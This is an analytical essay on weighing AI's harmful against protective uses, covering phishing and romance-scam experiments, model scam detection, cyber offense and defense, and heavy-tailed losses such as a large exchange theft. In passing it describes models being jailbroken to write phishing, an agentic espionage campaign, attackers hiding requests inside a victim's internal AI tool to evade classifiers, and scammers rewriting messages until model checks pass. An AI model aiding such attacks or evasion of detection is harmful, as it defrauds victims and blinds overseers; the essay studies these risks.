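Kleck and Gertz give good reasons to think the government survey misses many defensive gun uses. Its interviewers work for the federal government and record the names of everyone in the household aged 12 or over. They ask whether the victim did anything for self-protection, but never ask directly about guns. They ask this only of people who have already told them about a crime, so a woman who doesn't mention an assault by her husband has no chance to say she stopped him with a gun. In 1992, 88% of the violent crimes in the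 survey happened away from the victim's home. Carrying a gun outside the home was often illegal, so many respondents could report a defensive use only by admitting to a crime.

Other surveys also gave high numbers. Kleck and Gertz found 13 earlier surveys that asked about guns, and the 11 that allowed a comparable estimate all implied more than 700,000 defensive uses a year. But these surveys could share a bias, since they too asked large numbers of people about something that very few had done.

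### How a few false reports become millions

The main criticism is based on this shared bias. Hemenway (1997) argues in *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use* that asking people to report their own rare experiences easily leads to large overestimates. False positives can outnumber the real cases, as they can with classifiers that look for rare conversations. Respondents might exaggerate to look brave, or might remember an event from three years ago as happening last year, an error called telescoping.

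The United States had roughly 190 million adults in 1993, so 2.5 million is about 1.3% of them, equivalent to 65 people in the sample. The next table shows how many of those 65 reports would have to be false for different true totals, assuming every real user reported the incident and nobody had more than one that year.

| True uses a year | Real users in the sample | False reports needed | Share of non-users reporting falsely |
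|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 3 | 62 | 1.3% |
| 700,000 | 18 | 47 | 1.0% |
| 1,500,000 | 39 | 26 | 0.5% |
| 2,500,000 | 65 | 0 | 0% |

If 1.3% of non-users gave a false report, the survey's estimate would be 2.5 million uses when the true number was 116,000. *Defensive Gun Uses*, which analysed another national telephone survey, argues that a small share of false reports can produce a large overestimate even if every real user hides the incident.

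The government survey also limits this error because its interviewers ask only crime victims about defensive gun use. Suppose 5% of adults report a crime and 1.3% of those falsely add a defensive gun use. This would produce about 120,000 false reports a year nationally, while the same error rate among all adults would produce about 2.5 million. The two surveys could therefore differ by a factor of 20 even if their respondents were equally honest. This example does not show that all the reports are false.

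Kleck and Gertz think that people have more reason to hide a defensive gun use than to invent one, because it may expose them to prosecution. They argue that surveys of drug use and delinquency show that better methods usually uncover more of a controversial behaviour. In a later reply to Hemenway, they objected that he had no evidence of widespread false claims. The objection was fair, because showing that a small error could explain the result doesn't show that the error occurred. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, Hemenway also compared the claims of millions of uses with other evidence and concluded that the claims were invalid.

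In the telephone survey, supervisors called back everyone who reported a case, and the detailed questions should have removed many misunderstandings. But a respondent who described a real incident and gave the wrong year could still satisfy all four conditions. Kleck and Gertz argue that forgetting more than cancels out telescoping, and they note that the one-year questions gave a higher annual figure than the five-year ones. This could be because people forget older incidents or because they misdate them to the past year. Kleck and Gertz cite research that found forgetting matters more, relative to telescoping, as the period gets longer. Telescoping should therefore matter more in the one-year figures, which they consider their best.

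Concealment can't settle the dispute either, because the number of reports it could remove depends on how many people really used a gun, which is the number being estimated. It could remove at most three reports if three people in the sample had used a gun, but dozens if 100 had. The true total is probably above the government survey's figure, which leaves out uses connected to unreported crimes, and well below 2.5 million, which could be right only if almost no reports were false or many real users stayed silent.

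Both surveys also rely on respondents to decide what was defensive. Kleck and Gertz did not try to judge whether anyone's actions were lawful or moral. Two men who threaten each other with guns in an argument might each sincerely report self-defence, adding two protective uses to the count. Kleck and Gertz believe such fights are less common than criminologists have assumed, but their survey interviewed only one side of each incident.

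A difference this large can change whether defensive use appears more or less common than criminal use. If criminals used guns against people a million times a year (a number invented for illustration), the ratio of defensive to criminal uses would be 2.5 using the telephone survey's estimate and about 0.12 using the government survey's.

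## Experiments on what AI adds to each side

Both averages in the accounting rule, *h* for malicious uses and *b* for protective ones, compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. If 54 of 100 people click a link in an email that a model wrote, AI might be responsible for all 54 clicks or for none, depending on how many people would have clicked in the email the attacker would have sent without AI.

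Nobody can observe the same person both with and without AI, so experiments use a comparison group. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives the AI version, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else. In a head-to-head test, a model and a person attempt the same task. Both designs measure uplift only relative to the alternative the researchers chose, and the result can vary greatly with that choice.

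### AI-written phishing emails

The clearest example comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. They then sent them phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up information.

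| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

AI added 42 percentage points compared with the ordinary email and nothing compared with the experts. The first figure is a reasonable estimate of how much persuasiveness AI adds for a beginner who would otherwise have sent a generic message, and the second is a reasonable estimate for a skilled writer. The second estimate is also rough because the groups were so small, with a 95% range from about 28 points worse than the experts to 28 points better.

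The AI and the experts did slightly different jobs. The AI first searched the web for each recipient's work and interests, and found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group. If they had researched every recipient, they might have beaten the AI, but few attackers would have the resources to do that for thousands of people.

Saving labour may therefore matter more than raising the click rate. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, reports that a model can produce personalised phishing 96% faster than a person. If that means 96% less time, an attacker can write 25 messages in the time one used to take. Suppose a personalised message takes an hour to write by hand and 54% of recipients click whether or not AI wrote it. In 50 hours, the attacker gets 27 clicks without AI and 675 with it. The uplift again depends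 on the unit, since it is zero per message and 25-fold per attacker. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large, using an economic model that assumes attackers can recover the cost of building the system.

The click rates themselves probably don't carry over to ordinary inboxes. Participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so a message that mentioned their work may have seemed less suspicious. Email providers also blocked the first versions of the ordinary phishing email, and the researchers rewrote it until every service they tested let it through, whereas real attackers lose many messages to this filtering.

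*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on older people, whom scammers often target. The researchers sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link, in 4.5% of the emails. Participants knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful.

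This experiment had no group that received emails from human writers, so it measures how well AI phishing works but not what AI adds. The test described in Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?* can't supply the missing comparison, because the people, the scam and the definition of failure were all different. In that test, researchers posed as a government agency and contacted 644 people with an average age of 85.6. Of these, 16.4% fell for the scam completely and another 15.1% engaged but were sceptical.

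A click also does not necessarily lead to a loss. One of the 12 people who clicked in California, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Survey answers are even less direct evidence of losses. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which varied how much workplace detail an AI-written message contained, asked people whether they would open the link and explicitly does not treat their answers as clicks.

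### A week of trust-building

In romance-baiting, one of the costliest kinds of scam, a scammer befriends someone over weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do the befriending. Each participant chatted by text with two partners for seven days, believing both to be people. One was a person the researchers had trained in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

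Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) did what the AI asked and about four (18%) did what the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the AI more, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Every participant exchanged messages with both the AI and the human, so differences between participants can't explain the gap.

The compliance result is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Its statistical strength depends on how many people complied with both partners. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.03. If none of them did, it gives 0.18, which is weak evidence. Also, one partner recommended a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool, and they gave different reasons.

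The human partners had six hours of training and took part as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, often, violent bosses. The experiment may therefore overstate what AI adds to a professional operation. But it covers the stage that takes up most of the labour in such operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, and senior staff took over to ask for money. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

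### Whether models recognise scams

In studies of defensive use, researchers have mostly measured whether a model gives the right answer. Performance ranges from excellent to useless, largely because the tests cover different tasks.

Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports that two commercial models recognised scam scenarios with 97% and 87% accuracy.

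*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower scores. It tested nine models on 2,742 real samples, many of them posts from people asking Reddit whether something was a scam. The best model was right about 65% of the time, while answering "scam" every time would have scored 47%. But one of the three possible answers was "uncertain". Human labellers had marked 802 samples that way because nobody could judge them without information the user hadn't pasted in, such as the sender's address, which a better model couldn't supply either.

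Short text messages have the same problem. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested GPT-5 and several open-weight models on 175,430 scam texts, using a one-line question like one an ordinary user might type. GPT-5 and the Llama models raised few false alarms but missed many scams. They did well on fake delivery and road-toll notices, which follow templates. They did worst on "wrong number" messages, where a stranger pretends to have texted the wrong person and hopes for a reply. Such a message may contain nothing fraudulent yet. The test also understates false alarms, because the harmless comparison texts were general conversations rather than real messages from banks and couriers, which look more like scams.

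A conversation gives a model more information. For *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 conversations between a renter and someone offering a home, 240 of them scams. The models processed each conversation one step at a time and could output a recommendation that the renter continue, verify something, be careful or stop.

| Model | Stepped in during scams | Stepped in during legitimate conversations |
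|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |

Llama stepped in more often when nothing was wrong than when the renter was facing a scam. When Claude, the newest of the five, stepped in, it always did so before the scammer's key request, but 36 of its 231 interventions identified the wrong problem. A renter who is told that the agent is an impostor, when in fact the agent has no right to let the flat, might check the agent's identity and then pay.

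Detection accuracy also affects how many malicious uses a company finds. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them because friendly conversation looks harmless. A provider that relied on such filters would detect no scams of this kind.

### From a correct answer to money kept

A correct warning prevents a loss only if the person would otherwise have paid and then follows the advice. The harm that an average check prevents can be written as

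*b* = share of checks about real scams × share of those users who would have paid × share of scams caught × share of warnings followed × average loss

Suppose half of all checks concern real scams, 4% of the people asking about those scams would have paid, the model catches 90% of them, people follow 70% of the warnings, and the average loss is $500. Then the benefit *b* is $6.30 per check. Raising the share of scams caught from 90% to 97% adds only 49 cents. Reaching people who are twice as likely to pay would double the benefit.

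Accuracy matters more once we include false reassurance. In the same example, 5% of all checks are scams that the model calls genuine, and nearly all of those users would have ignored the message if they hadn't asked. If a tenth of them now pay, the model adds $2.40 of harm per check, reducing the net benefit to $3.90. At 97% accuracy, the net benefit is $6.07. An experiment that reports only detection accuracy omits most of the quantities in this calculation.

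A few studies include people. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), one group judged eight scenarios with AI help and another judged them without it. The help significantly improved people's ability to recognise scams, most of all fake job offers. Participants under 25 were the worst at spotting those offers and were less receptive to the AI's help. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a design closer to a real call, in which three groups watch the same video of a scammer posing as a prosecutor and two of them receive AI alerts during the call. The call is still staged, however, and the viewers have no money at stake. A user study in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) compares people's trust before and after they try a scam detector, but the researchers treat it as exploratory feedback rather than a controlled test.

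The best evidence that AI advice changes real choices comes from an experiment about investment fees. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that followed the same imaginary index. One fund always left the investor with more money, but the fees made it hard to tell which. Participants' pay depended on their choice. Some chose alone, and others first talked to a chatbot or a person who was randomly assigned to promote either the better fund or the worse one.

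| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid to persuade | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. This experiment is unusual because it measures help and harm from the same model, on the same task and against the same baseline, which makes it possible to calculate a break-even ratio. If a bad choice costs the same in both cases, it takes 29.3 / 23.6, or about 1.2, helpful conversations to offset each harmful one. The ratio is about 1.4 after adjusting for differences between the groups.

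Part of this imbalance arises because nearly two-thirds of people would have chosen well anyway, so the chatbot had more good choices to spoil than bad ones to fix. It corrected about 65% of the mistakes that people would have made alone, but spoiled only about 46% of their good choices. When nearly everybody makes the right decision unaided, as most people who receive a scam message do, even an excellent adviser has few mistakes to correct, while a dishonest one can do a lot of harm.

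The researchers also measured the model's accuracy separately from participants' choices. The model was right 99% of the time when asked which fund was better, but when it promoted the better fund to participants, about one in eight still chose the other.

These figures shouldn't be applied directly to scams. The participants took home an average of £4.46, while a scam can cost someone their savings. No participant received advice from an honest chatbot and a dishonest one at the same time, as someone might when asking ChatGPT about a message that another model wrote. The researchers also ran the groups on different days, so the comparison with people who had no advice assumes that similar people took part each time. The comparison between promoting the better fund and promoting the worse one doesn't depend on this assumption, because participants within each group were randomly assigned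 to one or the other.

### Attack and defence on the same software

In computer security, researchers can test how well a model attacks and defends the same system. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can find, exploit and patch flaws in real-world software. Each flaw has a dollar value based on a bug bounty, the reward a company pays for reporting it. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores.

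Using the same flaws for every task removes one source of error, since neither side gets an easier set. Scoring flaws by dollar value also keeps ten trivial ones from outweighing a serious one. But a bounty is what a company paid for a report, which may be far less than an attack would have cost its customers. The score also measures capability rather than uplift unless people attempt the same tasks without AI.

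The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested automated systems for finding and fixing software flaws. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports that competitors' systems found and patched previously unknown flaws in real software, including one in SQLite, a widely used database program. This was a success for defence, although an attacker could use the same ability to find flaws.

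Even if AI scores higher at patching than at exploiting, attackers may still have flaws to use, because the two sides may find different ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which attackers find 10 and defenders find and fix 30. If both search at random, defenders will fix only about three of the attackers' ten, leaving about seven that attackers can use. If both sides use similar models that find the same easy flaws first, defenders might fix all ten. Guo and colleagues raise the first possibility as a hypothesis, and a benchmark could test it by comparing which flaws repeated runs discover.

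A patch also has to reach users, and Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to install fixes. Meanwhile, publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw was, as in the experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes. A test that ends when the model writes a correct patch would count this as a success for defence, even though attackers can learn from the patch before users install it.

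### Which side gains first

Guo and colleagues argue that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term and may favour defenders later. One reason they give is that many defensive abilities can also be used to attack. A tool that finds flaws helps whoever runs it, and a tool that installs fixes automatically could install malicious software. This overlap is real, but a tool that helped both sides equally wouldn't favour either, so the conclusion depends on differences in how quickly and cheaply each side can use such tools.

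They describe several such differences. An attacker can try again after a failure and needs only one success, while a defender who misses one attack may lose everything. Attackers care most about scale and can tolerate an unreliable tool. But a defender's patch might break a hospital's computers, so people have to check it before installing it, and small organisations may lack the staff to do this.

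In the longer term, Guo and colleagues expect defenders to benefit from finding flaws before software is released, from mathematical proofs that a program is free of certain errors, and from earlier access to new models. As defenders remove the easy flaws, attackers have to spend more to find the rest. Large companies can also afford much more computing power than most criminals.

Some of this argument holds up better than the rest. Unreliable models were a serious obstacle to defensive use in 2025 and are a smaller one now. Vetted defenders have also gained early access to models through programmes such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview. Better models do less to shorten the delay in installing patches, which depends on testing, old equipment and staff time. The short-term advantage for attackers is therefore most plausible against organisations that update slowly, and much less certain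 against a company that can find a flaw, fix it and install the patch within a day.

The argument also applies differently to scams. People can't install a patch against them. Guo and colleagues found that AI was already supporting large-scale attacks on people, while most AI attacks on software had appeared only in research. But a scam check needs no testing or deployment, and anyone with a phone can use one immediately.

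### Outside the laboratory

In an experiment, everyone in a group gets the tool, but in ordinary life people decide whether to use it. If people check about one scam message in 200 with ChatGPT, as guessed earlier, and losses are spread evenly across messages, perfect advice that everybody followed would prevent only 0.5% of losses. Similarly, a large uplift for attackers causes little harm if few of them use AI. Experiments can estimate *b* and *h*, but the number of uses has to come from logs or surveys.

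Opponents also respond to each other, which most tests don't allow. The scammers in Xu and colleagues' conversations followed fixed scripts whatever the model advised. Heiding and Lermen point out that real attackers can run their messages through the same models that people use for checking, and rewrite them until they pass. Detection rates from a fixed set of scams therefore probably overstate how often models would catch scammers who do this. Potential victims can also adapt, and may grow warier of flattering and well-informed strangers.

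Results also go out of date quickly. Guo and colleagues note that studies from 2023 to mid-2024 found AI-written phishing less effective than human-written phishing, but by the end of 2024 Heiding and colleagues had found no difference. A model may also pass a software test because of a mistake in the test's design, or fail because the task is impossible. Guo and colleagues cite one set of hacking exercises in which several tasks were broken or unsolvable.

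A field experiment could avoid some of these problems on the protective side. A bank could invite a random half of its customers to use an AI scam checker and then compare the two halves' losses, counting everyone invited, even those who ignored the invitation. If 2% of customers lose money to scams each year and the invitation reduces that to 1.8%, the bank would need about 73,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be unethical to run the matching experiment for attackers, which would mean giving a random half of a group of scammers a better model and counting their victims.

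## How much harm one use can cause or prevent

Experiments estimate what AI adds to a typical attempt, but the average harm per malicious use, *h*, may depend mostly on very unusual attempts. A failed attempt to write malware and a successful break-in at a government ministry can each count as one malicious use. Protective uses also vary widely, from checking an obvious fake to fixing a flaw in software that millions of people run.

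### From a dating scam to a spying campaign

The cluster of accounts behind the Indonesian dating scam in OpenAI's February 2026 report was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Based on what the scammers typed, OpenAI thinks they may have been making thousands of dollars a day. If "thousands" means $2,000 to $9,000 and "hundreds" means 200 to 900, the scam took in $60,000 to $270,000 a month, or about $70 to $1,350 per victim. If the cluster had 20 accounts (an invented number), each would account for $3,000 to $13,500 a month.

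The scammers did some of their bookkeeping in ChatGPT, including daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take from that person at the end. A usage log can therefore contain some evidence about losses, although criminals may exaggerate to impress their bosses. Currency conversion can also introduce errors. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim, which OpenAI gives as $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200.

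The same AI output can also have very different effects depending on how people distribute it. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key reason people engaged with the dating scam. In a Russia-linked propaganda operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some accounts posting them were more popular.

For other operations, there isn't even a rough total. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the network in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, and its members wrote of individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this and doesn't know the total losses. Some conversations also mentioned workers' debts, apparent detention and escape attempts.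 If people were being forced to work there, the scam victims' financial losses would leave out a large part of the harm.

The harm from spying is even harder to measure in dollars. It may take years to appear, and a government may never learn how someone used its secrets. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which got the maximum risk score, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues note that dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many techniques as the campaign did. The campaign differed because its software let Claude chain the stages of an attack and make decisions along the way. A count of requests would not show this difference.

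### Speed, scale and depth

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth.

Speed is how quickly an attacker can work. One extortion group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Scale is how many targets the attacker can reach. Another group broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Depth seems to mean how far the attacker gets into a target's systems and data. Russian-speaking spies stole the software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out its design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

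These three effects can multiply. Suppose an extortionist without AI breaks into four companies a month and costs each one $50,000, for a total of $200,000. AI halves the time per break-in, and the extortionist uses the saved time to break into four more companies, which raises the total to $400,000. If AI also helps find more valuable data and doubles the loss per company, the total is $800,000. The uplift is $600,000 a month, because $200,000 of harm would have happened without AI.

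Speed adds harm only if attackers use the time they save to carry out more attacks, or if they finish before defenders can respond. In the first case, an estimate of scale may already include the added harm, so adding a separate estimate for speed could count it twice.

Anthropic's approach is useful because it directs investigators towards the effects that matter for *h*. But investigators can see only what attackers did with AI, so Anthropic's statement that several of these campaigns would have required many skilled operators just a year earlier is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. The cases are also the most notable ones the company found, so averaging them would greatly overestimate *h* for malicious use in general.

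### A theft through the victim's own AI tool

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea has denied this.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. In September, they used a fake job interview to trick a second engineer into downloading malware. On October 20, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they emptied the wallets.

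Requests sent through the internal tool would have appeared to come from Binance's own staff, and many might have looked like normal engineering work. A classifier could easily have labelled them ordinary, or even protective if they resembled a security check. If the tool ran on an outside company's model, that company would have seen a legitimate customer. Anthropic's September report describes a political hacker who hid in a similar way during a month-long campaign, using stolen keys and mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners.

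Nobody outside the investigation can say how much of the loss to attribute to AI. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were classic methods and that "none of it required a model". The AI tool added little or no harm if the attackers could have reached the two developers' computers some other way, but if it was essential, a handful of requests contributed to a $6.3 billion theft.

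AI also played a part that no usage log would record. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the June infection began when the engineer, looking for an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement. The attackers exploited demand for AI tools, whether or not they used a model to prepare the advertisement.

### How one theft changes an average

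Losses are heavy-tailed when a few very large ones make up much of the total, as with thefts linked to North Korea. COIN360, a cryptocurrency price site, cites figures from the security company CertiK that put losses from these thefts at $6.75 billion across 263 incidents between 2016 and the months before the Binance theft. The theft from the exchange Bybit accounts for $1.46 billion of that.

| Incidents included | Total | Average |
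|---|---|---|
| All except Bybit (262) | $5.29 billion | $20 million |
| All (263) | $6.75 billion | $26 million |
| All, plus Binance (264) | $13.05 billion | $49 million |

Ten years of data would have given an average of $26 million, and one more incident almost doubled it. Most of these thefts probably involved little or no AI, but the same problem applies to any estimate of *h*. A company that studied hundreds of malicious uses could still get the average badly wrong if its sample missed the worst one.

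Counts of successful defence have the same weakness. Constantin reports that Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. That is 57 successful defences to one successful theft, but the defences would have needed to prevent an average of about $110 million each to offset a loss of $6.3 billion. Some may have, since an attacker who gets into an exchange can take a great deal, but the count doesn't show how many.

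### What a protective use can prevent

Most scam checks probably prevent no loss, but a few can prevent large ones. Suppose 15,000 of the 15 million monthly checks on ChatGPT prevent a loss. Of these, 14,900 save $1,000 each, and the other 100 each stop someone from handing over $1.2 million in savings. The total is about $135 million, or $9 per check, and almost 90% of it comes from those 100 checks, which are one in every 150,000.

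Because of this, a small follow-up study would usually greatly underestimate *b*, the average harm that a protective use prevents. If OpenAI followed up 10,000 randomly chosen checks in this example, it would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the 100 that prevented the most harm. If it missed them all, it would probably estimate the benefit at about $1 per check instead of $9.

Software patches can prevent far more harm per use, because one fix protects everybody who installs it. Suppose AI helps a developer find and fix a flaw in a program on 10 million devices. Without the fix, there is a 5% chance that criminals would exploit the flaw, affecting 1% of the devices and causing an average loss of $200 per affected device. The expected loss is $1 million. If 90% of the devices receive the patch in time, the fix prevents $900,000 of harm, as much as 100,000 average scam checks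 in the previous example.

The credit due to AI could be much lower, because a person might have found the same flaw a month later. AI would then have prevented only that month's attacks. The credit could also be much higher if the program ran in hospitals or banks. Many searches for flaws find nothing, and *b* has to include those too.

Companies that report prevented losses often don't say what would otherwise have happened. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that Binance's AI systems blocked $10.53 billion in "risky funds" between early 2025 and early 2026. It also reports that they prevented 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts. The ratio of these totals, about $460 per attempt, is a poor estimate of *b* because the totals may describe different events. Also, blocking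 a suspicious transfer doesn't save anyone money if the transfer was legitimate or the owner later sends it another way. Still, if even a tenth of the $10.53 billion would otherwise have gone to criminals, these systems prevented about a billion dollars in losses.

### A break-even example in dollars

The accounting rule compares the usage ratio with *h* / *b*, so it also gives the harm each malicious use would have to add to cancel out the protection. If each of OpenAI's 15 million messages a month counts as one scam check, 1 in 1,000 checks prevents a loss, and the average loss is $9,000, then the checks save $135 million a month. At a usage ratio of 3, there are 5 million malicious uses a month, and they cancel that benefit if they add an average of $27 in harm each.

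Apart from the 15 million, these inputs are invented. The next table varies them.

| Checks | Share that prevent a loss | Loss prevented each time | Malicious uses | Monthly saving | Break-even harm per malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1 in 1,000 | $9,000 | 5 million | $135 million | $27 |
| 15 million | 1 in 10,000 | $9,000 | 5 million | $13.5 million | $2.70 |
| 15 million | 1 in 100 | $9,000 | 5 million | $1.35 billion | $270 |
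| 15 million | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 5 million | $7.5 million | $1.50 |
| 5 million | 1 in 1,000 | $9,000 | 5 million | $45 million | $9 |
| 15 million | 1 in 1,000 | $9,000 | 15 million | $135 million | $9 |

The fifth row is for the case where a typical check takes three messages, so 15 million messages represent only 5 million checks. The last row uses a ratio of 1, which "up to three" also allows. Changing the share of checks that prevent a loss has a much larger effect than either of these changes, because nobody knows that share to within a factor of ten.

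Harm of $27 per malicious use seems high for a single request to translate one line of a scam conversation, which the scammer could have put through an ordinary translation program, but low for a request that produces a text message for 50,000 people. If 1 in 100,000 recipients lost $1,000 and AI doubled the number of replies, the second request would add $250 of harm on average.

A rare, very large loss can reverse the result. Suppose the average malicious use adds $20 of harm. The 5 million uses then add $100 million a month, and AI lowers harm by a net $35 million a month. If AI also made possible one theft of $6.3 billion, offsetting it would take 15 years of such savings. According to Binance's account, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by November 3. Offsetting the remaining $3.45 billion would still take about eight years.

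AI could have this effect without being essential to the theft. If it raised the thieves' chance of success by 0.6 percentage points, it would add about $38 million in expected harm, more than a month's savings.

The result also depends on how often such thefts happen. If AI makes one possible every ten years, the average cost is $52.5 million a month, more than the $35 million AI saves in a month without a theft, so AI raises harm overall. If AI makes one possible only every 20 years, the average cost is about $26 million a month, and AI lowers harm overall. An analyst couldn't tell these cases apart from one year of data, because even at the higher rate, 119 months out of 120 would show only the saving, and the chance of a whole year without a theft would be about 90%.

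Rare benefits should be counted the same way. If defenders using AI prevented a theft of this size once a decade, that would add $52.5 million a month to the protective side and cancel out the disaster. But prevented disasters are harder to notice, because a patched flaw that nobody exploits doesn't make the news. Leaving out rare events on both sides gives a fair comparison only if they balance.

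### When both sides do more

The calculations so far treat *h* and *b* as fixed, so doubling both kinds of use doubles both harm and protection. In practice, the effect of one more use depends on how much attackers and defenders are already doing.

Losses can grow more slowly than malicious use because attackers compete for the same victims. Suppose 1,000 people would fall for a certain scam and each could lose $5,000 once. If scammers contact these people at random 1,000 times, they reach about 632 of them. With 2,000 contacts they reach about 865, so doubling malicious use increases losses by only 37%. This limit doesn't always hold, because for some people one loss leads to another. OpenAI banned scammers who posed as lawyers helping fraud victims recover their money.

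In computer security, more activity by both attackers and defenders can eventually reduce harm. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how conflicts change as both sides invest more. They used contest success functions, formulas that turn both sides' investments into an outcome such as the attacker's chance of winning. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

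The earlier example of a program with 100 flaws can show why. Suppose attackers and defenders make the same number of searches, and defenders fix everything they find. Each search finds one of the 100 flaws at random, possibly one the searcher's side already knows about. This illustration is simplified, and its mathematics differs from that of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

| Searches by each side | Usage ratio | Flaws attackers find | Flaws attackers find and defenders don't |
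|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 1 | 26.0 | 19.3 |
| 70 | 1 | 50.5 | 25.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 77.9 | 17.2 |
| 300 | 1 | 95.1 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 99.3 | 0.7 |

When there are few searches, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more flaws to use. As searches become numerous, defenders find nearly everything the attackers do. The number of flaws left for attackers therefore rises from about 9 to 25 and then falls to less than 1, even though the usage ratio is 1 in every row.

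A higher ratio isn't necessarily safer either. With 29 searches by attackers and 87 by defenders, the ratio is 3 and attackers have about 10 flaws to use. With 300 searches on each side, the ratio is only 1 but attackers have about 5.

The good news for defenders depends on fast patching. At 300 searches each, the two sides find about 90 flaws in common, and attackers find roughly half of those first. If patches take months to reach users, attackers can exploit about 45 flaws in the meantime, far more than the 5 that defenders never find. Developers also keep adding new code, which brings new flaws. The argument applies poorly to scams because nobody can patch them.

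Defenders would benefit from getting stronger models before attackers do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper AI training. More people can afford a model of a given ability, and those who spend the most can train even better ones. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers and then spread. In the meantime, these developers can use their stronger models to find flaws before people with weaker models exploit them.

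Slow patching can waste that head start. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a lead shrinks as the best models approach a limit on performance, and that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so much that even a better model can't provide a defence.

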